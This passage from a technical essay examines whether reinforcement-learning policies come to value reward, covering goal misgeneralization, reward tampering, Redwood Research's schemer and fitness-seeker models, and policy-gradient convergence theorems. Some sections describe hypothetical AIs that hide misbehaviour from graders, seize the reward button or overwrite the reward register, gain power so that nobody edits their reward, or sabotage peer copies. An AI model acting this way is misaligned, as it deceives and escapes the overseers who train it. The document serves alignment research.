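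In these cases the agents switched from pursuing one correlate of reward, the right-hand end, to pursuing another, the coin. They had no incentive to switch again, from the coin to reward itself, because reaching the coin always earned reward. The experiments are good evidence for Turner's claim about accurate graders, and they show that rare exceptions can change what an agent pursues. They don't test what happens when the exceptions come from the grader itself.

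Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove how rare the exceptions must be for a proxy to survive. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations in which pursuing the proxy can cost reward, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far below the best expected return a policy may fall and still count as approximately optimal. If

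$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

then some approximately optimal policy pursues the proxy everywhere, including after release. The reason is that such a policy loses nothing in most situations and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. For the askew camera, $\alpha$ is 0.02. The robot that values binned trash counts as approximately optimal if we tolerate a shortfall of 0.02, but not if we tolerate only 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove only that such policies exist. They don't model which policies training tends to find.

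They also propose a remedy, in which an adversary keeps choosing the situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. If an agent ignores coins, for example, the adversary moves them. This assumes that the reward is correct in the situations the adversary chooses, which they acknowledge may not be true. With the trash robot, the adversary would keep choosing situations where the camera was askew until the robot learned to hide trash. A method that stops agents from pursuing proxies for reward will also stop them from pursuing the intended task wherever the grader rewards something else.

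### What "reward" refers to inside the world

The example of the reward-valuing robot assumes that "reward" is one definite thing, which the AI researcher Leo Gao questioned in a response to Turner. The supervisor, the button, the wire, the program that computes the reward and the memory register that stores it are all physical parts of the world the robot acts in. A policy might aim to make the program output a large number, replace the program with one that gives higher rewards, overwrite the register, or even make a particular transistor misfire. Each of these is a preference about some fact in the world, and there is no special reason to call any one of them the preference for reward.

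Gao concludes that a policy can't care about reward as such, which agrees with Turner's main claim. A policy might want training to select it, and one could call this wanting reward. Gao points out that this is another preference about the world and doesn't involve reward, since a policy could in principle get itself selected without any reward being computed.

Gao does not find this reassuring. The best-scoring policies a robot could physically carry out include ones that tamper with the reward. Binning one wrapper earns 1. Taking the button and pressing it once a second for ten minutes earns 600, and overwriting the register could earn whatever number the register can hold. Gao expects a sufficiently powerful learning algorithm to find such policies, and the result would amount to wireheading without any desire for reward as such. How much this matters depends on which policies are available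 in training. If the button stays in the supervisor's hand and the register is out of reach, the best available policy may still be to bin trash.

A policy's conception of reward does not affect its training score, but it can greatly affect what the policy does afterwards. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a model that wants high reward for one short episode. If the model thinks of that reward as a number stored in a database, it might want to ensure that nobody ever edits the number, which would give it a reason to gain power and keep it long after the episode had ended.

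Gao also mentioned a policy that cares about a particular register even when that register isn't connected to the learning algorithm, and claimed that training would not select it. Turner asked why not. Selection happens only while the algorithm is running. A policy that fills the register and then disconnects the algorithm earns the same reward as one that fills it and leaves the algorithm connected, so training favors neither, apart from the effect of any later updates.

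This reply extends Turner's point about correlates to tampering. Even if the best-scoring robot grabs the button, we can't infer that it wants the button pressed for its own sake. In a note to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope suggests that an AI might seize the button to keep anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. A robot that valued clean floors could press the button 600 times to protect that value, and score exactly as well as a robot that valued pressing the button.

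### The behavioural selection model

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, developed the behavioural selection model, a way of reasoning about these ties. It is meant to predict which *cognitive patterns* will influence an AI after release. A cognitive pattern is a part of the AI's computation that influences what it does, such as a habit or a desire.

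The first step is to draw a graph of what the model's actions cause. For the trash robot, a simple version is a chain:

action → trash on camera → button press → reward → the update strengthens the pattern → the pattern influences the released robot → long-term results

The more a pattern's chosen actions help it keep its influence, the "fitter" it is, by analogy with biology. A pattern that makes the robot drop wrappers leads to few button presses, so training weakens it. A pattern can be fit whatever it aims at, as long as it chooses the right actions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes three main families of maximally fit motives by where in the graph they aim.

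*Fitness-seekers*, such as the reward-valuing robot, want influence after release or something shortly before it in the chain, such as reward. *Schemers* want something further along the chain and seek influence as a means to it. A robot that wanted offices to stay clean for decades could be a schemer. It would hide the trash in the 2% of episodes with an askew camera so that training didn't change its values, and it would score 1.00. *Kludges* are collections of motives from earlier in the chain that together produce the best-scoring behaviour, like the robot with a special habit for askew cameras.

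Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges behave almost identically in training, so reward alone can't determine which one training produces. Redwood Research proposes two other influences. The first is simplicity, which counts against kludges. A single goal that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more situations than a specialised habit does, and techniques that keep networks simple may also favour it. The second is that networks may lose computations they don't use. A schemer seeks reward only as a means to its long-term goal, so it needs a computation that makes it stop when reward no longer serves that goal. If that computation never affects its behaviour in training, it may fade, leaving a fitness-seeker.

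Both influences are plausible but unproven, and the argument from disuse can also count against fitness-seekers. Once a robot has good habits for every situation in training, thinking about reward is also unused computation, so it might fade in the same way and leave a kludge. Whether it fades depends on how often new situations still require the policy to work out what will earn reward, so Chan's point about breadth also applies here.

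The model also divides reward-seeking into motives that usually look alike. A robot might want a high reward for the whole episode, or it might want only what reinforces its current action. In simple policy-gradient methods, that second quantity is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma$ is 1, as is common for language models, then every action has the same return as the episode, and both motives lead to the same behaviour. A third robot might care about being the one that gets released, and give up reward if that helped.

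Redwood Research notes that practical algorithms don't always favour whatever earns the most reward. A pattern that training selects may therefore not maximise reward. Because PPO clips its updates, an enormous reward may strengthen a pattern no more than a moderately large one. A pattern that took risks for enormous rewards would then be strengthened less than one that aimed at being strengthened. GRPO compares each response with others in its group, so it could reinforce sabotage. If all eight robots in a group bin their trash, each has an advantage of zero. If one bins its trash and stops the other seven from doing so, its advantage is about 2.65, although its reward is unchanged and the group's average has fallen from 1 to 0.125.

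Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges are not the only possibilities. Redwood Research thinks it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, partly because of *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell a model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. If the supervisor told the robot to get the button pressed by any means, a robot that only followed instructions would hide trash when the camera was askew and score 1.00. It could then go back to binning trash when the instruction changed. Mallen also writes that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them, which he thinks might be the dominant influence.

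These motives can lead to different behaviour in some situations outside training. Carlsmith discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model a chance to get high reward by misbehaving. A model that wants only reward in the current episode should accept. A schemer might decline because it could lose far more later by revealing itself, and so might a robot that wants to be released. A refusal is therefore hard to interpret, especially since even a pure reward-seeker might refuse if it didn't believe the offer. Redwood Research takes the possibility of reward-seeking in current systems seriously, and argues in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that their misbehaviour increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

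### When the policy itself learns from reward

Turner limited his thesis to model-free policy-gradient methods. The writer Gwern objected that this restriction doesn't help, because a model-free method can train a network that is itself a learner, and the inner learner may pursue reward.

His example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives reward. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull the rewarded lever, on the left. If the experimenter then freezes the network's weights and rewards the right lever instead, the network keeps pulling the left one forever. It has learned an action that used to be rewarded, much as Turner describes.

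If the network also has a memory and sees the rewards it has received, and the levers are sometimes swapped during training, the best policy is no longer to always pull the same lever. After a swap, this network might pull the old lever five times, get nothing, and then change to the other, even though its weights are frozen. It has learned to estimate the probability that the levers have been swapped and to choose the one with the higher expected reward. The network behaves as if it has a model of the levers, although REINFORCE, the algorithm that trained it, contains none. Gwern concludes that we can't infer what a trained system pursues from the fact that its training algorithm doesn't pursue reward.

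An optimal policy for the trash robot could ignore reward entirely because the reward always came from the same events. But when the source of reward changes and the policy can observe its rewards, an optimal policy has to respond to them. A language model that runs tests on its code and revises it after each failure is in a partly similar position, because it sees something close to its score before the episode ends.

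Still, a network can respond to reward without valuing it. The lever problem has no task apart from getting reward, so the network never faces Turner's choice between the task and reward. Gwern also notes that, once the inner learner has solved the problem, a rule that needs far less computation could replace it: repeat the last choice if recent rewards have been good, and otherwise switch. That rule uses reward as a signal for which lever to pull, and it would earn about as much as the network that models the levers and plans for reward.

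## What the convergence theorems prove and how long convergence takes

We can infer what a trained model will be like from the best-scoring policy only if training gets close to that policy. Several theorems prove that it does in an idealised case, where every update uses the exact gradient. This assumes complete information about what every action earns, which Turner and Byrnes say real agents lack. Under that assumption, we can ask whether following the gradient leads to the best policy, and how soon.

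### What the theorems guarantee

The standard result used to be that policy-gradient methods approach a stationary point, which may be a poor one. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that with *tabular* softmax policies, which have a separate logit for every action in every situation, the expected return from every situation approaches the best possible value as the number of updates grows. The proof requires finitely many situations and actions, a small fixed step size, and a starting distribution that gives every situation some chance of opening an episode.

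With a small enough step size, no update lowers the return from any situation, so each return must approach some limit. Most of the proof rules out a limit below the best return, where a better action exists but its probability has shrunk to zero. The parameters usually don't converge, because the best policy tends to pick one action with certainty and softmax reaches a probability of 1 only when logits go to infinity.

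Without the assumption about starting situations, training can fail to reach an optimal policy. Mei and colleagues give an example where episodes never reach one situation and training settles on a policy that isn't optimal. For the trash robot, the assumption means that some training episodes begin with the supervisor's button on the floor. Pressing it earns reward, so the robot learns to press it and leave the trash. This robot would choose reward in Turner's test, but only because the theorem assumes that the test is part of training. Without such episodes, a tabular robot that found the button on the floor would act as it did before training.

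The theorem is also only about returns. A tabular policy is a list of numbers, with no internal computation that could amount to a belief about the supervisor or a desire for reward. So we can't infer from the proof what motives a neural network with the same return would have.

### How fast the return improves

Agarwal and colleagues gave no rate for this method and conjectured that it could be exponentially slow. Mei and colleagues then proved a rate. With one situation, rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4,

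$$J^* - J(\pi_{\theta_t}) \le \frac{1}{c^2\,t}$$

where $J^*$ is the best possible expected return, $t$ is the number of updates and $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in the run. If the policy starts by choosing uniformly among $K$ actions, the shortfall is at most $5K^2/t$. With three actions, it is at most 0.01 after 4,500 updates. Mei and colleagues also proved that the shortfall can't eventually shrink faster than in proportion to $1/t$.

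The difficulty is that $c$ depends on the whole course of training. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 was close to optimal after 100 updates. Another, which started with the first two probabilities swapped, drifted towards the action that earns 0.9 and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. For the hidden button, whose probability falls to about six in a billion, $1/c^2$ is roughly $3 \times 10^{16}$. The guarantee gives no useful bound until training has made more updates than that, although the robot would switch to the button much sooner.

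### Why a small gradient can mean little

The rate rests on an inequality that connects the size of the gradient to the distance from the optimum. With one situation, it follows from the formula for the gradient on a logit. For the best action $a^*$, that gradient is $p(a^*)\,(r(a^*) - J)$, and $r(a^*)$ is the best possible return $J^*$. A vector is at least as long as any of its components, so

$$J^* - J \le \frac{\|\nabla_\theta J\|}{p(a^*)}$$

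If the gradient has length 0.001, the inequality guarantees that the policy is within 0.002 of the optimum when the best action has probability 0.5, but only within 1,000 when that probability is one in a million. The robot with the hidden button has a gradient of length 0.014, so the inequality only guarantees a shortfall of at most 14,000, although the actual shortfall is about 9.

With many situations, the bound also depends on where the policy goes:

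$$J^* - J \le \frac{\sqrt{S}\;M}{\min_s p(a^*(s) \mid s)}\;\|\nabla_\theta J\|$$

Here $S$ is the number of situations, and $M$ is the largest ratio of how often an optimal policy visits a situation to how often the current policy does. If the current policy rarely reaches a room where an optimal policy spends much of its time, $M$ is very large.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of situations in which one of four actions leads towards a reward at the far end. The policy's parameters in this example are the action probabilities, not logits. In a chain of 602 situations, any policy that picks the right action less than a quarter of the time in each situation has a gradient shorter than $10^{-71}$, yet its return is at least 75 below the best. A computer that stores numbers in 32 bits would round such a gradient to zero. Algorithms that seek out unfamiliar situations can solve the same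 chain in a reasonable time, so the difficulty comes from following the gradient.

An engineer can't tell from a tiny gradient alone whether training has found the best policy. She would also need to know how probable the best behaviour is, which is hard to find out if she can't identify that behaviour.

### Waits that grow exponentially

Agarwal and colleagues' conjecture turned out to be right, and the truth was worse than exponential. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed tasks with at most three actions per situation where softmax policy gradient needs at least

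$$\frac{c_1}{\alpha}\,S^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, with rewards between −1 and 1. Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the *effective horizon*, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count. It is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Because the horizon appears in the exponent of an exponent, the bound is doubly exponential.

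Convergence is slow even though the policy starts by choosing uniformly among its actions, episodes start in every situation equally often, and the gradients are exact. The cause is a chain of situations that depend on one another. At each link, the policy can stop and collect about 0.5, or carry on for a reward close to 1, which it gets only if it also acts correctly at the earlier links. The earlier links lead to a final choice between a reward near 1 and one near −1. An untrained policy makes that choice at random, so carrying on is worth less than stopping, and training makes carrying on less probable. Carrying on becomes worthwhile only after the policy has nearly mastered the earlier links. By then, the probability of carrying on is so low that raising it again takes far longer than learning the earlier links did.

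Li and colleagues prove that the time to master a link is at least proportional to the 1.5 power of the time for the link two places earlier. If one link takes 1,000 updates and we ignore constant factors, the link two places later takes at least about 32,000 updates, and the links four and six places later take at least about 5.6 million and 13 billion.

The theorem concerns a worst case, and Li and colleagues don't give values for the constants, so we can't use it to estimate how long a particular task would take. It also applies only when the number of situations is at least proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$, which is a trillion when $\gamma$ is 0.99. But it shows that a guarantee of eventual convergence can be worthless in practice, even without sampling errors.

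The delay also depends on the algorithm. *Natural policy gradient* rescales the gradient according to how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each parameter. For a tabular softmax policy, this removes the factor $p(a \mid s)$ from the update, so each logit moves in proportion to the action's advantage alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this method gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates, however many situations and actions there are. In the hidden-button example, ordinary exact gradients with a step size of 1 needed about twenty million steps to make the robot favour pressing the button. Natural gradients with the same step size would raise the probability of pressing it from one in a million to about 98% in two steps. This requires knowing the advantage of pressing the button, which the idealised case supplies even though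 the robot almost never presses it.

Penalising very small probabilities also speeds up convergence, but it changes the policy that training converges to. Mei and colleagues study one such method, a bonus for randomness called *entropy regularisation*. With this bonus, the shortfall shrinks exponentially fast, but it is measured against a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the action's reward and $\tau$ is the strength of the bonus. With $\tau$ at 0.1, this policy picks an action that earns 1 only about 1.2 times as often as one that earns 0.98. Even after full convergence, an advantage as small as the one from the askew camera would hardly affect the policy's behaviour.

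### How training can lose the best response

The hidden button is improbable from the start, and Li and colleagues' chain relies on delayed rewards. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that exact gradients can also be extremely slow when a model makes a single choice and already gives the best response often. They measure a model's *coverage* by

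$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best responses} \mid x)}\right]$$

which is the expected number of samples needed to see a best response, averaged over prompts $x$. A low value means good coverage.

Their example has a single prompt. The best response has reward 1 and the runner-up has reward $1 - 3\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall we tolerate. The pretrained base model gives the best response with probability 1/6 and the runner-up with probability 1/3. It spreads the remaining half of the probability evenly over at least $1/\varepsilon$ responses with zero reward. Coverage starts at 6, so sampling the base model a few dozen times and keeping the highest-scoring response would almost certainly find the best one.

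REINFORCE does much worse. The average reward starts at about 0.5, so both good responses have an advantage of about 0.5. The runner-up is twice as probable, so the gradient on its logit is twice as large, about 0.167 against 0.083. The worthless responses are each so improbable that their logits barely move. The average reward therefore rises mainly because the runner-up's logit rises, which shrinks the probability of every other response, including the best, by the same factor. The best response's own logit rises too slowly to make up for this, and its gradient shrinks as its probability falls.

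The average reward climbs throughout this phase, while the probability of the best response falls almost to zero. Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*. Eventually the runner-up has nearly all the probability. The best response then recovers extremely slowly, because its advantage of only about $3\varepsilon$ is multiplied by its tiny probability.

The theorem covers any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64 and any step size $\alpha$ up to 1/5. If the policy stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return from update $T$ onwards, then at some earlier update its coverage was worse than $\tfrac{1}{7}e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$, and

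$$T \ge \frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

This holds for any strength of KL penalty towards the base model. With no penalty, the bound rises to $\tfrac{2}{315\,\alpha}\,e^{1/(16\varepsilon)}$. At the largest step size the theorem allows, the formulas give these minimum numbers of updates:

| Tolerated shortfall $\varepsilon$ | No KL penalty | Any KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
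| 0.01 | about 16 | 1 |
| 0.001 | about $4 \times 10^{25}$ | about 680 |
| 0.0001 | about $10^{270}$ | about 57 billion |

For a shortfall of 1%, the theorem guarantees almost no delay. The huge numbers appear only when we require near-perfection. The policy also loses little reward while it is stuck, about $3\varepsilon$. If we only care about performance, a stall that reduces reward by 0.3% hardly matters.

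It matters more for Christiano's argument, which relies on grader errors giving reward-based policies an advantage. Suppose honest work earns 0.997 on average and exploiting the grader's errors earns 1. If the base model exploits the grader one time in six, REINFORCE could first make this far rarer and favour it only after an astronomical number of updates. But if exploiting the grader earns the second-highest reward, training suppresses the honest response instead.

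### Why a KL penalty fails and resetting it works

A KL penalty towards the base model does not protect the best response. The penalty has to be weak, because the base model is far from optimal and a strong penalty would keep the policy close to it forever. Huang and colleagues prove that the policy can stay within $\varepsilon$ of the best return only if the penalty's weight is at most $3\varepsilon/\ln 4$, which is about 0.002 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. If the best response then becomes a thousand times rarer, the penalty acts like an extra reward of about 0.015 for giving it. The update also multiplies this bonus by the response's tiny probability, so the penalty becomes strong enough to matter only after coverage has collapsed.

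Their remedy is to keep resetting the penalty's reference policy. Training proceeds in rounds, and each round uses a strong penalty towards the policy from the end of the previous round. If a round finds the exact optimum of its penalised objective, the new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}$$

where $1/\eta$ is the weight of the penalty. Every response's probability grows by a factor that depends on its reward and not on how probable it already is, before rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best response therefore gains on all inferior ones in every round. With a single situation, this is the same update as natural policy gradient. After $t$ rounds the shortfall is at most $\ln(C_{\text{base}})/(\eta t)$, where $C_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's coverage. With coverage of 6 and $\eta = 1$, about 1,800 rounds bring it within 0.001.

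Real training can't solve each round exactly, but Huang and colleagues prove that close approximations suffice. For most prompts, the probability of a best response then stays at least half the base model's throughout training. The number of updates grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$, far slower than exponentially. They prove this for simplified versions of PPO, and a similar result for the kind of algorithm used to train the Kimi language models.

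The paper also compares the methods on a milder example, in which one response has a reward of 1, another has 0.8 and a hundred others have 0. The base model gave the best response one time in sixteen. REINFORCE with a weak KL penalty took 7,364 updates to reach an average reward of 0.99. It took 2,911 with a reset every 100 updates and 520 with a reset every 10. The speedup from resetting is far from exponential, as we would expect when the best response is clearly better than the second best.

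Huang and colleagues built the slow example to show slow convergence. They expect collapse to persist in more complex and noisy training, but they don't measure it in a language model. They prove their full guarantees for resets for *softmax linear* policies, whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the same features. They also treat a whole response as one action.

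Even so, the theorems undermine any general claim that reinforcement learning takes too long to find the reward-maximal policy. In Huang and colleagues' example, one algorithm takes exponentially long and another takes a manageable amount of time, with the same base model and rewards. Some developers already reset the reference policy during training.

### When the update is not a gradient

These results assume that the update follows the gradient of the expected return. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, point out that many modern algorithms do not follow it when the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. They discount later rewards but leave out the correct formula's outer factor of $\gamma^t$, which reduces the weight of actions taken at later steps. Nota and Thomas prove that the resulting expected update need not be the gradient of any function, so in general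 there is no quantity that training steadily increases. On some tasks, exact updates of this kind drive the policy towards the worst possible one.

For example, suppose a robot acts twice and can't tell the two moments apart, so it reaches out with the same probability $p$ each time. Reaching out at the first moment gives a reward of 1, which arrives at the second moment. Reaching out at the second moment gives an immediate penalty of 0.75. Always reaching out yields 0.25 overall, so the best value of $p$ is 1. Let $\gamma$ be 0.5. The delayed reward then counts for 0.5 in the update for the first action. The correct formula also multiplies the second action's update by an outer factor of $\gamma$, so the penalty counts for 0.375 and $p$ rises. Without the outer factor, the penalty counts for the full 0.75, which is more than 0.5, so training lowers $p$ towards zero, the worst policy.

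When $\gamma$ is 1, as is common for language models, the missing factor equals 1, so the problem disappears. It is still relevant to agents trained with discounting, including those trained on many of the games and robotics tasks that shaped people's intuitions about reinforcement learning.

### From tables of logits to neural networks

Large neural networks violate most of the assumptions behind the guarantees.

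| What the theorems assume | What happens with a large language model |
|---|---|
| Exact gradients | Training estimates gradients from a limited number of sampled responses |
| A separate logit for every action in every situation, or fixed features | Prompts share billions of parameters, and training changes the features |
| Every situation can start an episode | Training uses a limited set of prompts, and users later supply others |
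| Few enough actions for the bounds to be useful | A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ responses of 1,000 tokens |
| The policy class contains an optimal policy | A network of fixed size may be unable to represent one |
| As many updates as convergence requires | Developers stop after a limited number |

These differences don't all slow convergence. With shared parameters, training on one prompt can make a good response to another worse, which can't happen with a table of logits. But sharing can also let a model apply what it learns on some prompts to others. A network that learns to reason about its grader on common prompts may do the same on rare ones, and so find high-reward responses there without the separate updates that a table would need.

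## Exploration and agents that influence their own training

Exact gradients account for the reward for every action, but real training updates the policy using only the actions it has taken. Turner and Byrnes therefore conclude that a learner may never discover the best-rewarded behaviour, and that a learner that understands its own training may deliberately avoid it.

### Rewards the learner never finds

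Turner's drug example is about *value iteration*, an algorithm that keeps a table of how much future reward each situation leads to. It sweeps through the table again and again, recalculating every entry:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the situation that action $a$ leads to. Suppose you earn a reward of 1 per step by staying at home, while cocaine on the other side of the world, 200 steps away, would give you 1,000 and then nothing more. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, staying at home forever is worth 100. Each sweep carries the cocaine's value one step closer to your home. After about 200 sweeps, the table values going to get it at $1{,}000 \times 0.99^{200}$, or about 134, which is more than 100, so the best policy according to the table is now to set off.

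Value iteration starts with a complete model of the environment, so it can calculate the drug's value without anyone taking it. A learner without such a model has to try the drug before the drug's reward can change the learner. Byrnes added that complete exploration would include dropping an anvil on your own head, which would end the learning.

Q-learning uses the learner's own experience to estimate how much future reward each action in each state will lead to. Chan's appraisal of shard theory mentions an extreme case in which the initial estimates are too pessimistic and the learner always picks the action with the highest estimate. In a predictable world, this learner will forever repeat the first rewarding route it finds.

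Turner's other example is AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Turner supposes that a glitch awards a million points for one precise sequence of 300 actions. The highest-scoring policy would exploit the glitch, but even if AlphaStar chose the correct action with probability 0.9 at each step, it would complete the sequence only about once in 50 trillion games. Turner concluded that training would not find the glitch in a realistic amount of time.

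In a footnote, he added that the policy might settle into its existing strategies so fast that it could miss the glitch even if training ran forever. He said this felt plausible but he hadn't checked the maths.

The maths is short. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the policy finds the glitch in episode $t$, given that it hasn't found it before. Then

$$P(\text{never}) = \prod_{t=1}^{\infty} (1 - p_t)$$

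As long as every $p_t$ is below 1, this product is positive exactly when the sum $p_1 + p_2 + \dots$ is finite. The result depends on how quickly the probability falls:

| Chance of finding it in episode $t$ | Found within a million episodes | Found within a billion | Ever found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one in a million | 63% | almost 100% | 100% |
| One in a million at first, halving every 10,000 episodes | 2% | 2% | 2% |
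| $0.01/t$ | 13% | 19% | 100% |

In the second row, the first 10,000 episodes contribute 0.01 to the sum, the next 10,000 contribute 0.005, and so on, for a total of 0.02. Turner's footnote is therefore right if the probability falls exponentially. In the last row, the learner is certain to find the glitch eventually, but it needs almost $10^{30}$ episodes to have a 50% chance of finding it.

This also explains why Turner warned, in the thread under Chan's appraisal, that anyone who argues from infinite training has to be careful about the order in which they take limits. The chance of finding the glitch goes to 1 if we fix a positive probability and let the number of episodes grow forever, but it goes to 0 if we fix the number of episodes and let the probability shrink.

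As with the hidden button, the calculation assumes the agent discovers the glitch by accident. A language model that had read about the glitch might exploit it deliberately in its first game. Chan expected pretraining and imitation of people to fix many of the worst exploration problems.

### What sampled updates guarantee

Whether a policy can miss the best action forever depends on its update rule. Most of the proofs are about *bandits*, problems in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several actions in the same situation.

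Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, proved that sampled natural policy gradient can pick the worse of two actions forever. The better action earns a reward of 1 and the worse earns 0. If training subtracts a fixed baseline of −1, the worse action's 0 becomes +1, so taking that action makes it more probable. With a step size of 1 and a policy that starts out choosing the worse action 73% of the time, repeatedly choosing it raises that figure to 91%, 97%, 99% and so on. The product of all these probabilities is about 0.64, so in nearly two-thirds of runs the policy never tries the better action. In Chung and colleagues' simulations, with 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the share of runs that got stuck rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

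The trash robot example shows how much sampling matters. With exact natural gradients, the robot would switch to the hidden button in two steps. If it instead updates after each episode, using only what it did and no baseline, each binned wrapper raises binning's logit by about 1, which divides the button's probability by about 2.7. The chance that the robot ever presses the button is then less than two in a million. If it did press the button early on, that one update would add about ten million to the button's logit, and the robot would press it forever.

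*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a general test. If the policy happens to take the same action every time, the probability of taking any other action shrinks as $1/t^{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the action's *committal rate*. If $\kappa$ is above 1 for some inferior action, these probabilities add up to a finite number over time, and the policy can get stuck on that action forever. For natural policy gradient, $\kappa$ is infinite. For the ordinary softmax gradient it is exactly 1, because the update to an action's logit contains the factor $1 - p(a)$, so each further success strengthens the action less as its probability approaches 1.

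They also proved that, without outside information about which action is best, no algorithm in a broad class can both converge to the optimum with probability 1 and sometimes converge faster than $1/t$. They argue that PPO is close enough to natural policy gradient for this to explain why its results vary so much between random seeds. One remedy is to train several copies and keep the best. If each run independently fails 20% of the time, all five runs fail only 0.03% of the time.

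A good baseline is another remedy. According to *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), subtracting the policy's average reward restores convergence to the best policy for sampled natural gradients, at least when rewards contain no noise. The baseline helps mainly by making the policy commit to an action more slowly. PPO and GRPO both estimate a baseline of this kind, so we can't apply the robot's two-in-a-million figure to them. But Chung and colleagues found that the baseline that minimises noise in the update can still leave a policy stuck on the second-best of three actions, while a noisier one guarantees that it reaches the best.

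Developers can also force exploration. Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient finds the best action if training keeps sampling every action often enough and corrects for the difference between the sampling rule and the policy. Trying each action at least 1% of the time is enough. This works well for a single choice, but it would guarantee only a $0.01^{300}$, or $10^{-600}$, probability of triggering AlphaStar's glitch in each game.

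### When convergence is certain

For the ordinary softmax gradient, theory contradicts Turner's footnote. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that with a small constant step size, a sampled policy converges to the best action with probability 1. The policy keeps trying every action forever because no action's probability can fall faster than in proportion to $1/t$, which also rules out the exponential decline that Turner imagined.

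*Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant step size. The proof first shows that the policy can't take the same action forever. If it did, the other actions' logits would stay finite, and the repeated action's logit would stop growing because of the factor $1 - p(a)$. Every other action's probability would then stay above some fixed positive number, so the policy would be certain to try one of them eventually.

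The policy can't alternate forever between two inferior actions while trying the best action only finitely often. If it did, the worse of the two would earn less than the policy's average, so its logit couldn't grow without limit. The best action's logit would also stay finite, because the policy would try it only finitely often. The best action's probability would therefore always be at least a fixed fraction of the worse action's. But the worse action's probabilities would add up to infinity over training, so the best action's would too, and the policy would have to keep trying it.

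Even when convergence is certain, it can take a very long time. In simulations with four actions, every run with a step size of 1 or 10 converged quickly. With a step size of 100, one run in ten was still far from the optimum after a million steps, and with 1,000, three in ten were. Small steps can also be slow. Mei, Zhong and colleagues started the best of ten actions at a probability of 2% or 3% and saw long stretches with hardly any improvement.

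Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, puts a limit on the *regret*, the total reward lost by not always taking the best action. For $k$ actions and $n$ episodes, the expected regret is at most proportional to $k \ln(k) \ln(n) / \eta$, provided that the step size $\eta$ satisfies

$$\eta \le \frac{\Delta_{\min}^2}{120\, \Delta_{\max} \ln(nk)}$$

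Here $\Delta_{\min}$ is the gap between the best and next-best average rewards, and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the gap between the best and the worst.

Suppose exploiting a grader's errors gets a reward of 1, honest work gets 0.997 and the worst action gets 0. For ten actions and a million episodes, the theorem requires a step size of at most about five billionths. A million steps of that size can't move any logit by more than 0.005, so the policy would barely change. The theorem is therefore no use for predicting whether training would find such a small advantage.

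A better proof might remove the logarithm from this condition, but the square of the gap seems unavoidable. Lattimore's *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) studies the same algorithm in continuous time and constructs a problem with one best action, a close runner-up and many worthless alternatives. If the step size is too large a multiple of the squared gap, the regret grows in proportion to the length of the run, much as if the policy had settled on the runner-up. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), another continuous-time analysis, also proves logarithmic regret for small learning rates.

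These results weaken one of Turner's arguments but not others. An ordinary softmax policy facing a single repeated choice (a bandit) can't permanently overlook the best action. However, *Small steps no more* assumes that no two actions have the same average reward and that each action has its own logit, and its proof doesn't immediately extend to problems with many situations. A bandit learner can also always try again, because nothing it does can destroy it, close off part of the world or stop the updates, so Byrnes's anvil has no counterpart in a bandit.

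### Whether a rare discovery is necessary

Christiano thought the focus on exploration was misplaced, because if graders make mistakes in ordinary episodes, those episodes already contain all the evidence training needs.

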